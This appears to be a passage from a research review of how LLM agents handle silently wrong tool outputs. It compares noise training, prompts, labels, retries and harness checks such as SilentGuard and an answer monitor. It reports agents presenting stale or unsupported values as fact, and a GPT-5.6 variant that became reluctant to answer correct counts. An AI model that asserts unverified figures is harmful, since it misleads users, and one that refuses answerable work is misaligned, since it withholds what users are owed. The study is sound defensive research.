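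A study also needs a comparison agent trained for the same amount on the same tasks, but with tools that always work. Reinforcement learning usually improves an agent at its tasks, and a more capable agent copes better with tool faults even if it never saw one in training.

False distrust is the hardest of these effects to measure because it is rare. At the usual 80 percent power and 5 percent significance level, a study needs about 760 clean episodes per agent to detect a rise from 1 to 3 percent, but only about 200 faulty episodes to detect a fall in adoption from 90 to 80 percent. The main results in *When Tools Lie* come from 31 problems, and a false-distrust rate of 3 percent would produce about one case in 31 clean trials.

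Four training experiments bear on the question, but none of them measured everything on the list:

| Study | Faults in training | Closest measure of checking | Score with correct tools | New kinds of fault in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Noisy users, four kinds of tool noise | Number of tool calls | Slightly higher | None reported |
| Yang and colleagues | False search results | Adoption, with no accurate source to consult | Mostly lower | None |
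| Zhou and colleagues | Typos, duplicate tools, misleading tool descriptions | Retries after an error message | About the same | Overt runtime errors |
| Wu and colleagues | Overt errors | None | Lower when 10 percent of calls failed | None, since the test tools worked |

### Training with a mixture of noise

The most favourable results come from *Learning to Act under Noise*, in which Chen and colleagues present a training method called NoisyAgent. They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies, and on food delivery, in-store services and travel. A larger language model inserted the noise. On the user's side, it made the simulated customer vague, inconsistent or long-winded. On the tool's side, it altered randomly chosen results in four ways:

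| Tool noise | What the agent receives | Warehouse example | Can it be silently wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | An error | "Request timed out" | No |
| Incomplete | A truncated result | A log without the second shipment | Yes, if nothing marks the gap |
| Misleading | Incorrect or inconsistent information | A stock count of 412 | Yes, if it is plausible |
| Redundant | Unnecessary details | The correct count among several paragraphs of text | No |

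Only the incomplete and misleading results are relevant to cross-checking. When Chen and colleagues added user noise, they kept the underlying task the same so that it remained solvable. They describe no similar safeguard for misleading tool results, such as testing whether the agent could have detected each one.

#### Clean and noisy attempts

For each task, the agent makes many attempts in parallel, some with noise and some without. Training starts with no noise, and the noisy share never exceeds half. The reward is then normalised separately for the two groups:

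$$A_i^{\text{clean}} = \frac{r_i - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}, \qquad A_j^{\text{noise}} = \frac{r_j - \mu_{\text{noise}}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}}$$

Here $r$ is an attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its own group.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the warehouse task. In four of them the stock tool returns the correct count of 142, and all four succeed. In the other four the tool returns 380, and the agent succeeds only in the one where it opens the log.

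| Attempt | Advantage, all eight together | Advantage, groups separate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, accepts 142 | +0.77 | 0 |
| Faulty, opens the log | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Faulty, accepts 380 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

If all eight attempts share one average, the four clean attempts get credit for accepting the tool's output, although they succeeded only because their tool happened to work. They get as much credit as the attempt that opened the log. With separate averages, the agent learns nothing from the clean attempts, and the attempt that opened the log gets more than twice as much credit as it does with a shared average.

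This seems a sensible design for teaching cross-checking, since it compares each attempt only with others that faced the same conditions. Attempts with only correct tool outputs still matter, because they penalise the agent for needless distrust.

#### The schedule

A schedule decides when to make the noise worse. For each kind of noise, it compares success on clean and noisy attempts at the same tasks:

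$$\Delta = \text{clean success rate} - \text{noisy success rate}$$

When Δ falls below 0.05, the schedule increases the share of noisy attempts and makes them harder, for example by altering tool results more often. If the agent succeeds in 60 percent of clean attempts and 57 percent of noisy ones, Δ is 0.03 and the noise increases. If it succeeds in 48 percent of noisy attempts instead, Δ is 0.12 and the noise stays at its current level.

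A small gap doesn't always mean the agent has adapted. An agent that solves only 4 percent of clean tasks has a gap below 0.05 even if the noise ruins every attempt. A builder who uses such a schedule should therefore also require a minimum success rate on noisy attempts.

#### Results

Chen and colleagues compared NoisyAgent with the same reinforcement learning method, a variant of GRPO called GSPO, without noise. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter model are average scores over four runs of each task:

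| Tasks | No noise in training: clean test | No noise in training: noisy test | Noise in training: clean test | Noise in training: noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 46.49 | 31.80 | 47.59 | 36.40 |
| Airline | 37.50 | 32.50 | 40.00 | 38.00 |
| Telecom | 39.04 | 34.43 | 40.79 | 38.38 |
| Delivery | 21.25 | 16.00 | 22.25 | 21.50 |
| In-store | 23.00 | 15.00 | 24.00 | 16.25 |
| Travel | 4.50 | 2.75 | 5.00 | 4.75 |

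Noise training improved every score for both models, by 1.25 to 7 points on noisy tests and by 0.5 to 3 points on clean ones. The researchers suggest that noise makes the training tasks harder in a useful way. The clean gains are small, and the tables give no margins of error. Still, the results show no sign that the agent became so distrustful that it failed more often with working tools.

Training with noise made the 8-billion-parameter model more robust to noisy conditions, but unevenly across tasks. Noise lowered its score on Delivery tasks by 5.25 points when it had trained without noise, and by only 0.75 points when it had trained with it. The drop on Retail tasks shrank from 14.7 points to 11.2, while the drop on In-store tasks hardly changed, from 8 points to 7.75.

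The researchers also removed parts of the method and repeated the Delivery experiment with the smaller model:

| Version | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50 | 22.25 |
| Constant noise difficulty, no schedule | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| No reinforcement learning | 11.75 | 13.75 |

The full method gained 9.75 points on the noisy test, but ordinary reinforcement learning without noise accounts for 4.25 of them. Without a comparison agent, a reader could have credited the whole gain to training with noise.

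Keeping some attempts free of noise mattered far more than the schedule. When every attempt had noise, the agent learned almost nothing and did worse on noisy tasks than an agent trained without noise. Chen and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. A shortage of successes may also have contributed, because the method discards any group in which every attempt fails. None of these versions removed only the separate normalisation, so its contribution is unknown.

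### Did the noise-trained agent check more?

The closest evidence is a count of tool calls on Retail tasks with the smaller model:

| Training | Calls, clean test | Calls, noisy test | Extra calls under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 13.9 | 6.8 |
| Without noise | 7.4 | 13.7 | 6.3 |
| With noise | 6.7 | 11.4 | 4.7 |

The noise-trained agent made fewer calls under noise than the untrained model, and its number of calls rose less when noise was added. Chen and colleagues conclude that it avoided redundant interactions. It could still have checked better, since an agent could replace five useless retries with one look at the log. But the better scores aren't evidence of more cross-checking, and the number of calls doesn't distinguish a check from a retry after an error or a lookup repeated because a customer was vague.

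The trained agent also wrote more, averaging 4,248 tokens per episode under noise, compared with 2,014 for the untrained model. It wrote almost as much with working tools (3,923 tokens), so most of the extra text was not a response to faults. The study doesn't report how often the text warned the user about a suspicious result.

In one Retail example, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse from two different orders, while the tools sometimes fail or return corrupted fields. Both agents verify the customer's identity and find the right items. The untrained agent then recommends desk lamps and discusses student discounts but never processes the return, while the noise-trained agent makes the two return calls.

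Under noise, the noise-trained agent solved 23 Retail tasks that the untrained model did not. In 78 percent of them, the untrained model had gathered all the information it needed but failed to take the decisive action, so the trained agent's advantage there was completing the task rather than correcting a false belief. The comparison also uses the untrained model, so the difference may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the noise.

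Neither the main results nor the appendices separate user noise from tool noise, or misleading results from timeouts. The improvement could come partly from catching false values, or in principle entirely from better handling of error messages and vague customers.

It is also hard to tell how far the improvement would transfer. Several of the same researchers helped create the noisy test, AgentNoiseBench, which combines user noise with tool noise, as the training does. The main text describes automatically generated training tasks, but an appendix lists tasks from τ²-Bench and VitaBench, the two benchmarks the test is based on. The comparison between training with and without noise is still fair if both agents trained on the same tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how either agent would do on unfamiliar work. All the tests also took place in simulated environments.

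### Training on false search results

Yang and colleagues measured the adoption of wrong values directly. They trained three models on factual questions with simulated search results, then gave them 418 other questions. In one test the search results were correct, and in the other they supported a believable wrong answer. The researchers tried four kinds of training:

- Supervised fine-tuning on 194 successful runs with correct search results.
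- The same fine-tuning with 64 more runs, in which a model had resisted a wrong result.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another. Each of the 327 pairs contained two responses to the same wrong result, and the preferred one resisted it.
- GRPO on 452 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted search result, and a reward of 1 for the right answer.

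The first row shows each model before training, and the other rows show changes in percentage points. Accuracy is measured with correct search results, and adoption with wrong ones.

| | Qwen3-30B accuracy | Qwen3-30B adoption | GPT-OSS-20B accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B adoption | Gemma-4-31B accuracy | Gemma-4-31B adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.8% | 83.1% | 94.5% | 68.8% | 95.5% | 67.2% |
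| Fine-tuning, correct results | −1.2 | −1.2 | −11.0 | +12.1 | −7.2 | −6.1 |
| Fine-tuning, with resistance | −2.2 | −4.5 | −8.9 | +9.7 | −3.6 | +4.4 |
| DPO | −1.7 | −4.8 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 | −2.5 | +0.2 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +0.8 |

DPO was the only method that lowered adoption of wrong answers in all three models. Its largest effect was on Qwen3-30B, where adoption fell from 83.1 to 78.4 percent. For the other two models, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the effect include zero.

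GRPO raised adoption in two of the three models, but the increases are small and the intervals for all three models include zero, so the result is better described as no clear effect than as harm. The comparison for Qwen3-30B is weaker than the others because the researchers ran the trained and untrained versions with different settings for handling the conversation history.

Fine-tuning had larger effects, but the wrong outputs did not always cause them. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of adopting wrong answers rose by 12.1 points after training only on runs with correct results. Qwen3-30B generated all the example runs, so the other two models were learning to imitate a different model, which may have disrupted their usual behaviour.

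Comparing the two kinds of fine-tuning isolates the effect of the examples of resistance. Adding these 64 examples lowered adoption by about 3 points for Qwen3-30B and 2 points for GPT-OSS-20B, but raised it by about 10 points for Gemma-4-31B. The experiment used few examples and had mixed results, so it gives little reason to expect that demonstrations alone will solve the problem.

Yang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation with a smaller model, Gemma-4-12B. The model writes its own answers, and training pushes it towards the words that a teacher model considers more likely. Three versions differed in how much of the training material contained wrong search results:

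| Version | Accuracy with correct results | Adoption of wrong results | Questions on which it received the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 93.1% | 79.1% | 359 of 418 |
| 10% corrupted | 71.8% | 80.6% | 175 |
| 25% corrupted | 73.0% | 82.2% | 180 |
| 80% corrupted | 58.6% | 81.3% | 91 |

After training, all three versions were 20 to 35 points less accurate when given correct results. They were also slightly more likely to adopt wrong ones, but that increase is much harder to interpret than the loss of accuracy, because the adoption rates cover different questions before and after training. The trained versions received the planted answer on far fewer questions, perhaps because they searched less often or wrote poorer queries.

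### Why the search test could not reveal cross-checking

These results don't establish that training on wrong outputs fails to teach agents to check. The test gave the agents almost nothing to check against, because the editing removed every known spelling of the correct answer from the search results. While the trained models were being tested, network access was off and every search drew on a stored collection of results.

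An agent that had learned to cross-check would search again with different words, find more altered results that seemed to confirm the wrong answer, and accept it. It would get the same score as an agent that accepted the first result.

The only reliable evidence left was the model's own memory, apart from an occasional indirect clue that the editing missed. The test therefore measured whether training made models trust their memory more when it conflicted with a search result, not whether it taught them to look for a second source.

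#### What the GRPO training rewarded

The GRPO training had much the same limitation. Each attempt began after a fixed search result, and the model wrote an answer of at most 512 tokens. The reward depended on that answer, so the training reinforced ways of reading the supplied result but did not reward deciding to search again.

The corrupted search results came in four equally common forms. One gave a believable wrong answer, another an unrelated answer and a third an absurd answer. In the fourth, one of the five results gave the wrong answer and the other four gave the right one. Only this fourth form, about one in eight of all the training prompts, included evidence in the search results that the model could use to identify the right answer.

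Even there, a model could succeed by believing whatever most of the results said, and that rule fails in a test where the results have been edited to support the same wrong answer. The rule also worked on the half of the training prompts that had correct search results. This may help explain why adoption didn't fall, although the experiment didn't test that explanation.

For the other three forms, an attempt could normally earn the reward only by trusting memory, so the model had to know the answer already. If it didn't, all four attempts at the question would normally fail, and every advantage would be zero. The model also needed its memory to tell false results from true ones, so it couldn't learn when to doubt a result from questions it could answer only by searching.

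#### Scale

The amount of training was also modest. GRPO went through 904 prompts once with four attempts each, about 3,600 answers in total, and changed only a small set of added parameters. NoisyAgent used tens of thousands of attempts and three to five days on 32 or 64 high-end processors. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the scales they tested, and DPO may well have a larger effect with more than 327 pairs.

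A small change would let their test measure cross-checking. The search tool could keep returning the wrong German chancellor, for example, while a second tool, such as an encyclopedia, returned the right one. The researchers could then count how often the agent consulted the encyclopedia and record how it handled the conflict, before and after training. They would also need questions on which the search tool was right and the encyclopedia outdated, so that the agent couldn't succeed by always believing the encyclopedia.

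### Training on other faults

Some evidence of transfer comes from training without wrong tool outputs. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on altered tool-use problems, a method they call ToolRL-DR. The alterations included typos in the user's request, a second tool with the same name, and misleading tool descriptions. They kept runtime errors, such as timeouts and malformed data, out of training and then tested the model on them.

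The new model recovered about 27 percent of the accuracy that a model trained on unaltered problems lost to runtime errors. The researchers think the training made the new model more persistent in retrying. Its accuracy without faults was 64.3 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the ordinary model, each with a margin of about 6.5 points.

This is evidence that robustness can extend to a kind of fault that was absent from training. But the test rewarded retries after an error message, so an agent could do much better without questioning a plausible number.

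In the trip-planning experiment by Wu and colleagues, a 10 percent rate of overt errors harmed training. This seems to conflict with NoisyAgent, where training still worked with noise in up to half of the attempts. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues let any call fail at random, so most runs probably contained a failure, and nothing guaranteed clean attempts at the same task for comparison. NoisyAgent's result with noise in every attempt is consistent with this explanation, because accuracy on the clean Delivery test fell from 21.25 to 14.75. The two experiments also differ in model size and tasks, so the share of clean attempts may not fully explain the conflict.

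One version of ToolRL-DR, however, kept its accuracy even though every training problem was altered. The type of alteration may explain this. A typo in a customer's request usually leaves the right tool call clear, so the model can still succeed and learn from it, but a failed or false tool result can deprive the agent of information it needs for the rest of a long task.

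## Prompts, labels and external checks as alternatives to training

Instead of training an agent to check a stock count, a builder can request the check in the prompt, have the tool label its output, make a second look compulsory, or use separate software to compare the figures. Training is worthwhile only if it works better than these methods. The best training method Yang and colleagues tried lowered the adoption of false search results by less than 5 points in one model and about 1 point in two others.

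### Instructions in the prompt

The same researchers tested three instructions on six models. COMPARE tells the model to compare tool outputs with its own knowledge and the constraints of the task. VERIFY tells it to use tools again when an output conflicts with something. DISCLOSE tells it to report conflicts and explain the basis for its answer. Accuracy is measured with correct outputs and adoption with believable wrong ones:

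| Tool and measure | No instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

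COMPARE lowered adoption of wrong results most for searches and summaries, but it also made agents less accurate when those tools returned correct results. For searches, it lowered adoption of wrong results by 7.8 points and accuracy on correct results by 3.3 points. Even if every wrong answer it prevented became a right one, it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30 percent of search results were wrong. VERIFY lowered adoption less for searches but did not reduce accuracy, so its only drawback is the extra tool calls.

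The search test probably understates what VERIFY can do, because every further search supported the same wrong answer. With the code executor, where an agent can run a test program, VERIFY lowered adoption by almost 10 points. DISCLOSE hardly changed adoption, but adoption is a poor measure of DISCLOSE because an answer can contain a wrong value and still warn the user.

An instruction also does little if the agent sees no reason to apply it. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned. Across the nine faults, the share of runs with a wrong or unsupported claim fell from 17.3 to 13.7 percent. The share fell from 15 to 6 percent when a file was off limits, but went from 38 to 40 percent when the data was partial. An agent that adds up half of the rows and believes it has all of them has no reason to think it is making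 anything up.

### Labels on tool outputs

A tool's provider could tell the agent how far to trust an output. Yang and colleagues added labels to wrong search results and told the same six models to consider them:

| Label on the wrong results | Adoption |
|---|---|
| No label or instruction | 75.4% |
| Source: Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit, X | 72.4%, 72.2%, 72.0%, 71.1% |
| Reliability score: 0.95, 0.50, 0.10 | 73.7%, 71.8%, 71.5% |
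| Reliability: High, Low | 74.9%, 70.3% |

The named source made almost no difference. Adoption fell slightly even with a reliability score of 0.95, so the instruction itself may explain part of the effect. The clearest contrast is the 4.6-point gap between "High" and "Low", and "Low" reduced adoption in all six models. Models still adopted 71.5 percent of the wrong answers that carried a reliability score of 0.10, though they had little other information to judge them by.

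These labels appeared only on wrong results. A real provider couldn't label results this way because it doesn't know which ones are wrong. It could label a whole service as unreliable, but the label would then also appear on correct results, and this experiment didn't measure how many of those the agents would reject.

A date is a more practical label, because the provider usually knows it. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a program that records an agent's run with working tools, then replays it with one tool response changed. In one scenario, the agent must find India's most recent population figure, and the program replaces the 2024 figure of 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The altered response included the year, so strictly speaking it was not silently wrong, but three of five agent set-ups still presented the old figure as current.

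Steering changes the model's internal activity instead of what it reads. Yang and colleagues tried it on two models besides Qwen3-30B. Both adopted fewer wrong numbers from the code executor, but without a similar gain in right answers. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

### A compulsory second look

Giving an agent a way to check doesn't mean that it will. In *When Tools Lie*, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31 mathematics problems with tools, while hidden software replaced at most one tool result per problem with a plausible wrong one. The experiment compared four policies:

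- The agent solves the problem with no special check.
- After the agent submits an answer, the software always asks it to check its reasoning, tool use and answer, and to submit again.
- The agent may ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result. The copy sees the problem and the result, but not the agent's reasoning.
- The agent may check a result with a different operation, for example by substituting a solution back into its equation.

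| Policy | Haiku, right answers | Sonnet, right answers | Corrupted trials with some kind of check | False distrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special check | 72.4% | 81.5% | Not reported | Not applicable |
| Compulsory second look | 100% | 100% | 90.9% | 3.2% |
| Optional reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% | 68.5% | 0% |
| Optional different method | 79.3% | 84.6% | 74.5% | 0% |

The optional checks helped little, largely because agents seldom used them. They called the fresh reviewer in 7 of 54 corrupted trials and the checking tool in 19 of 55. Under these two policies, agents were right in 76 of the 78 trials where they checked in any way, including by redoing the calculation, and in 12 of the 31 where they didn't. Agents may have checked mainly when an error was easy to spot, so these figures probably overstate how much checking helped.

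A false distrust rate of 3.2 percent means that each model flagged one correct tool output in 31 trials, which didn't reduce its final accuracy. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 17 percent. The perfect scores also warrant some caution because the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and a repeated call returned the correct value. In 11 of the 55 corrupted trials with a compulsory second look, the agent repeated exactly the same call.

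#### Checking or simply trying again

*When Tools Silently Lie* separates the value of checking from the value of a second try. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 118 questions about small data tables, and only the first relevant tool output was wrong:

| Method | Right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 16.9 seconds |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% | 35.9 seconds |
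| A second attempt that checks the first answer | 90% | 33.6 seconds |
| The same, with a checklist in both attempts | 97% | 39.8 seconds |

An ordinary second attempt, without any instruction to check, did at least as well as explicit verification. The fault had passed by the second attempt, so later calls could return correct data. The ranking of the three slower methods is less certain because the automatic grader missed some correct answers. When two people graded a sample of 20 tasks by hand, they found that the second attempt that checked the first answer was right on all 20, while the automatic grader had credited it with only 16.

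Another experiment, using public data tables, varied the evidence agents had when they either started again or reviewed their first attempt. With clean evidence, agents that started again were right in 48 of 48 runs, and agents that reviewed were right in 47 of 48. With fully corrupted evidence, both groups were right in 0 of 48. In another test, where later outputs could also be wrong, agents adopted a wrong answer after a fresh check in 101 of 1,572 runs. In 78 of those 101, every relevant check had returned corrupted data. Starting again or reviewing therefore helps little without independent evidence.

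Mazumder and Lia found the same limit for automatic retries. Their program applies a possible fix and runs the agent again on the same fault. For the weakest agent, a Llama model, retries raised success after timeouts from 3 of 10 scenarios to all 10. Success with stale data stayed at about 3 to 4 of 10 with every fix they tried, presumably because a stale value gives the software no error to react to. Success with silently empty results rose more, from 1 of 10 to 4 with handling that accounts for the tool's output format, and to 7 with all the fixes together. Each fault was tested in only ten scenarios, but the difference between timeouts and stale data is large.

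Retrying every call can also do harm. When Dip and colleagues sent every call twice in ToolMaze's multi-step tasks with faulty tools, agents repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run. A system that retried only suspicious calls repeated these actions 0.24 times per run.

### When the agent has nothing to fall back on

An agent that rejects a wrong output still needs an answer from somewhere. *Don't Blindly Trust It* measures this fallback by comparing accurate tool outputs, persistently wrong ones and none at all, with the same prompt and the same permitted actions. The scores run from 0 to 100:

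| Task and model | Accurate outputs | No outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several pages, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions needing several pages, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Judging whether claims are true, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Mathematics with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

In every row, the agent scored lower with a tool that kept misleading it than with no tool. The scores also give a rough idea of how reliable a tool has to be. If GPT-4o can't tell good outputs from bad, it does better without the search tool once more than about 21 percent of tasks have misleading results throughout. For Qwen2.5-7B the threshold is about 56 percent, because it has less knowledge of its own and more to gain from searching.

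The wrong search results in the table were passages from other pages, which is a severe test. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so it may often have run out of steps while still looking for better results, rather than accepting the wrong ones. An instruction to answer from memory after a few useless searches might recover some of the lost points. A general warning that tool feedback may be unreliable raised scores by only 1.4 to 5.7 points.

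A re-query verifier helped one model but harmed another. For every search, the verifier draws two results independently and compares their words. If the overlap is at least half, it passes the result to the agent. Otherwise, it tells the agent that the search found nothing.

| | 30% of results misleading | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results accepted, Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5% | 23.2% | 8.3% |
| Change in score, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
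| Change in score, Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The verifier never accepted a misleading result in the Qwen runs, but it also seems to have rejected many accurate ones. At these three rates, two independent draws would both be accurate 49, 25 and 9 percent of the time, which almost exactly matches the share of results the verifier accepted. It evidently rejected an accurate result whenever the other draw was misleading. A stale cache would cause the opposite error, because it would return the same wrong page twice and the verifier would accept it.

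Qwen2.5-7B depended less on these results than Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 2.9 without any. The same pattern appeared within one model. When 70 percent of results were misleading, verification raised Qwen's success rate by 27.4 points on the 73 questions it could answer from memory and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other 227. The gain is much clearer than the loss, which is well within the margin of error, but the full set of comparisons didn't consistently reach the threshold the researchers had set beforehand.

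### Software that withholds a result

Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a system that runs in the harness and checks each result against rules that a correct service must obey, instead of leaving the decision to the agent.

Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many samples passed quality control and come from a tumour. The true answer is 60, but the service ignores the tumour condition and returns 150, the number that passed quality control. The harness sends two further queries. One asks how many samples passed quality control and do not come from a tumour, and the other asks how many passed in total. If the service ignores the condition again, both return 150. The two parts then add up to 300 when the total is 150, so at least one answer must be wrong. SilentGuard proceeds as follows:

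1. If the result passes every check, the harness gives it to the agent.
2. If the result fails, the harness sends the same call once more and releases the new result if it passes.
3. If the result fails again on an exact rule, such as the sum above, the harness removes the number and tells the agent that it couldn't be verified.
4. If the agent then reports a count that hasn't passed the check, the harness rejects its answer. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

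Some checks are only patterns found in earlier correct outputs, such as two fields usually matching. Such a pattern may have exceptions, so SilentGuard normally attaches a warning and leaves the number visible. It estimates the false-alarm rate of a pattern that held in *n* earlier outputs as 1/(*n* + 2) and withholds a result only if that rate is at most 1 percent. That requires at least 98 correct examples, which no pattern in the experiments had.

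Dip and colleagues compared SilentGuard with weaker versions of the same idea. In one, a second language model judged each result. The table shows averages for seven freely available models on the catalogue tasks:

| Protection | Wrong answers, faulty service | Right answers, working service |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Prompt urging caution | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| Judge without the extra queries, gives advice | 71.7% | 80.7% |
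| Judge without the extra queries, blocks results | 70.8% | 83.7% |
| Judge with the extra queries, gives advice | 71.2% | 86.5% |
| Judge with the extra queries, blocks results | 6.1% | 81.7% |
| Warning from the exact check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| The same, with permission to give no number | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard | 1.7% | 84.9% |

Blocking didn't help without the extra queries, because a judge can't see from a silently wrong count that anything is wrong. The queries didn't help much either if the agent could ignore them. The judge with access to them flagged 82.4 percent of the runs with a fault, but in 77.4 percent of the flagged runs the agent reported the suspect count anyway. Letting the agent say that the count couldn't be determined greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the rate for individual models still ranged from 0 to 59 percent of runs. With SilentGuard, no model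 exceeded 4 percent.

#### Abstaining instead of recovering

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. When the service was faulty, 95.8 percent of runs ended without a number, and the share of right answers fell from 16.4 to 2.4 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often faults occur. At a fault rate of 25 percent, agents with SilentGuard answered 67 percent of tasks and got 3.3 percent of those answers wrong, while agents without it answered 90 percent and got 24.6 percent of those wrong. Per 1,000 tasks, this amounts to about 650 right and 20 wrong answers with SilentGuard, and 680 right and 220 wrong without it.

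These figures cover six kinds of fault that the sum can usually expose. On six other kinds, which the researchers wrote after finalizing the method, wrong results fell only from 61.1 to 24.5 percent, and right ones fell from 38.9 to 19.0 percent. All the remaining wrong results came from faults that left the sum intact.

A simpler rule, rejecting any filter name that isn't in the service's published list, did much better at recovering right answers from real services. The researchers gave agents documentation for nine public research databases with the name of one filter slightly wrong, and the databases ignored the unknown name without returning an error. Agents gave a wrong count in 89.8 percent of runs without protection and 21.3 percent with SilentGuard, while right answers rose from 3.5 to 69.5 percent. The rule alone did just as well, so it accounts for nearly all of the improvement.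 It turns a silent failure into an overt one, which agents handle well. When the filter name was right but the documentation gave a wrong date format, SilentGuard still cut wrong answers from 97.1 to 20.0 percent, but only 2.9 percent of answers were right.

### A monitor for the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that mostly sends the agent back to try again. It consists of a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some ordinary code. After the first visible error in a run, the model reviews every step and can suggest a correction, for example when the agent keeps repeating a hopeless call. Before the agent submits its answer, the monitor applies further checks:

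- Code looks for the answer's main values in the tool outputs. If none of them appears there, the agent has to revise its answer.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
- For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the figure from the rows that the agent retrieved. This comes before any objection that a value is missing from the outputs, because a correctly calculated total may not appear in them.
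- The language model judges only whether the answer addresses the original question.

The agent can revise and resubmit once, so a mistaken objection doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong final answer. Mistaken objections were common in an earlier version, which just asked a language model whether the answer was made up. Of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 to wrong ones.

With the full monitor, the share of runs with a wrong or unsupported claim fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent, and correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. So the monitor, unlike SilentGuard, helped agents recover. The two Llama models improved most, with correct answers rising from 19 to 39 percent in one and from 33 to 55 percent in the other. Some of that gain may come from a stronger model's advice rather than from the checks themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of false claims fell by 6.9 percentage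 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

The monitor was weakest on partial data, the fault most like a silent wrong output, where false claims fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. It never intervened in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, because its step-by-step review starts only after an error message. The final checks don't help much either, since if an agent adds up only half of the rows, its total still matches the rows it received. In the warehouse, the monitor would approve a report of 380 units because the stock tool returned 380.

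### Where a trained habit could help

The alternatives cover different faults and have different costs:

| Method | Faults it can catch | Extra cost | Right answers lost | Needs a known rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERIFY instruction | Conflicts that the agent notices | Some tool calls | Almost none on average | No |
| Compulsory second look | Mainly faults that clear or that the agent can recalculate | One more pass | None in a small test | No |
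| SilentGuard | Faults that break a rule | Up to six queries per count | Most of the few that agents would get right despite a fault | Yes |
| Monitor | Visible errors, unsupported values, wrong totals | 6.4 model calls per run on average | More gained than lost overall | For some checks |

SilentGuard needs no additional model calls, and its runs with a fault took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 47.2 for the judge. Where an exact rule exists, training an agent to apply it seems unnecessary, because software applies it every time. Of 84 documented operations in 13 public services, 61 allow an exact check. But only 5 of the 16 single-item lookups among them do, and a stock count is a single-item lookup. In the warehouse, the stock equals 500 minus the logged shipments, but somebody has to notice that the two tools are related and write the rule down. A trained agent might find such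 relations itself, which would matter most in a company with hundreds of tools and few written rules.

Training could also improve what agents do with evidence. Dip and colleagues told three versions of GPT-5.6 to run the exact check themselves. These runs took place on a company's internal platform, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Wrong answers with a faulty service fell to 4.5 percent on average, but right answers with a working service also fell, from 92.1 to 20.4 percent, apparently because the agents had become reluctant to answer at all. Rewarding right answers in clean episodes is a natural way to teach an agent to report a count once the count has passed the check.

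Dip and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence for this division of labour. They fine-tuned a small model to refuse to give a number when a count was faulty. The model also refused on kinds of fault absent from its training, but only when it could see the harness's check, so it had learned to act on evidence of a fault but not to find that evidence itself.

After SilentGuard's harness withholds a stock count, a trained agent could also think of checking the shipment log, judge whether the log is independent and work out the answer. An experiment to show that training helps would have to give the untrained agent the VERIFY instruction and the same external checks as the trained agent, then compare their right answers, wrong answers and false distrust at an equal number of tool calls.
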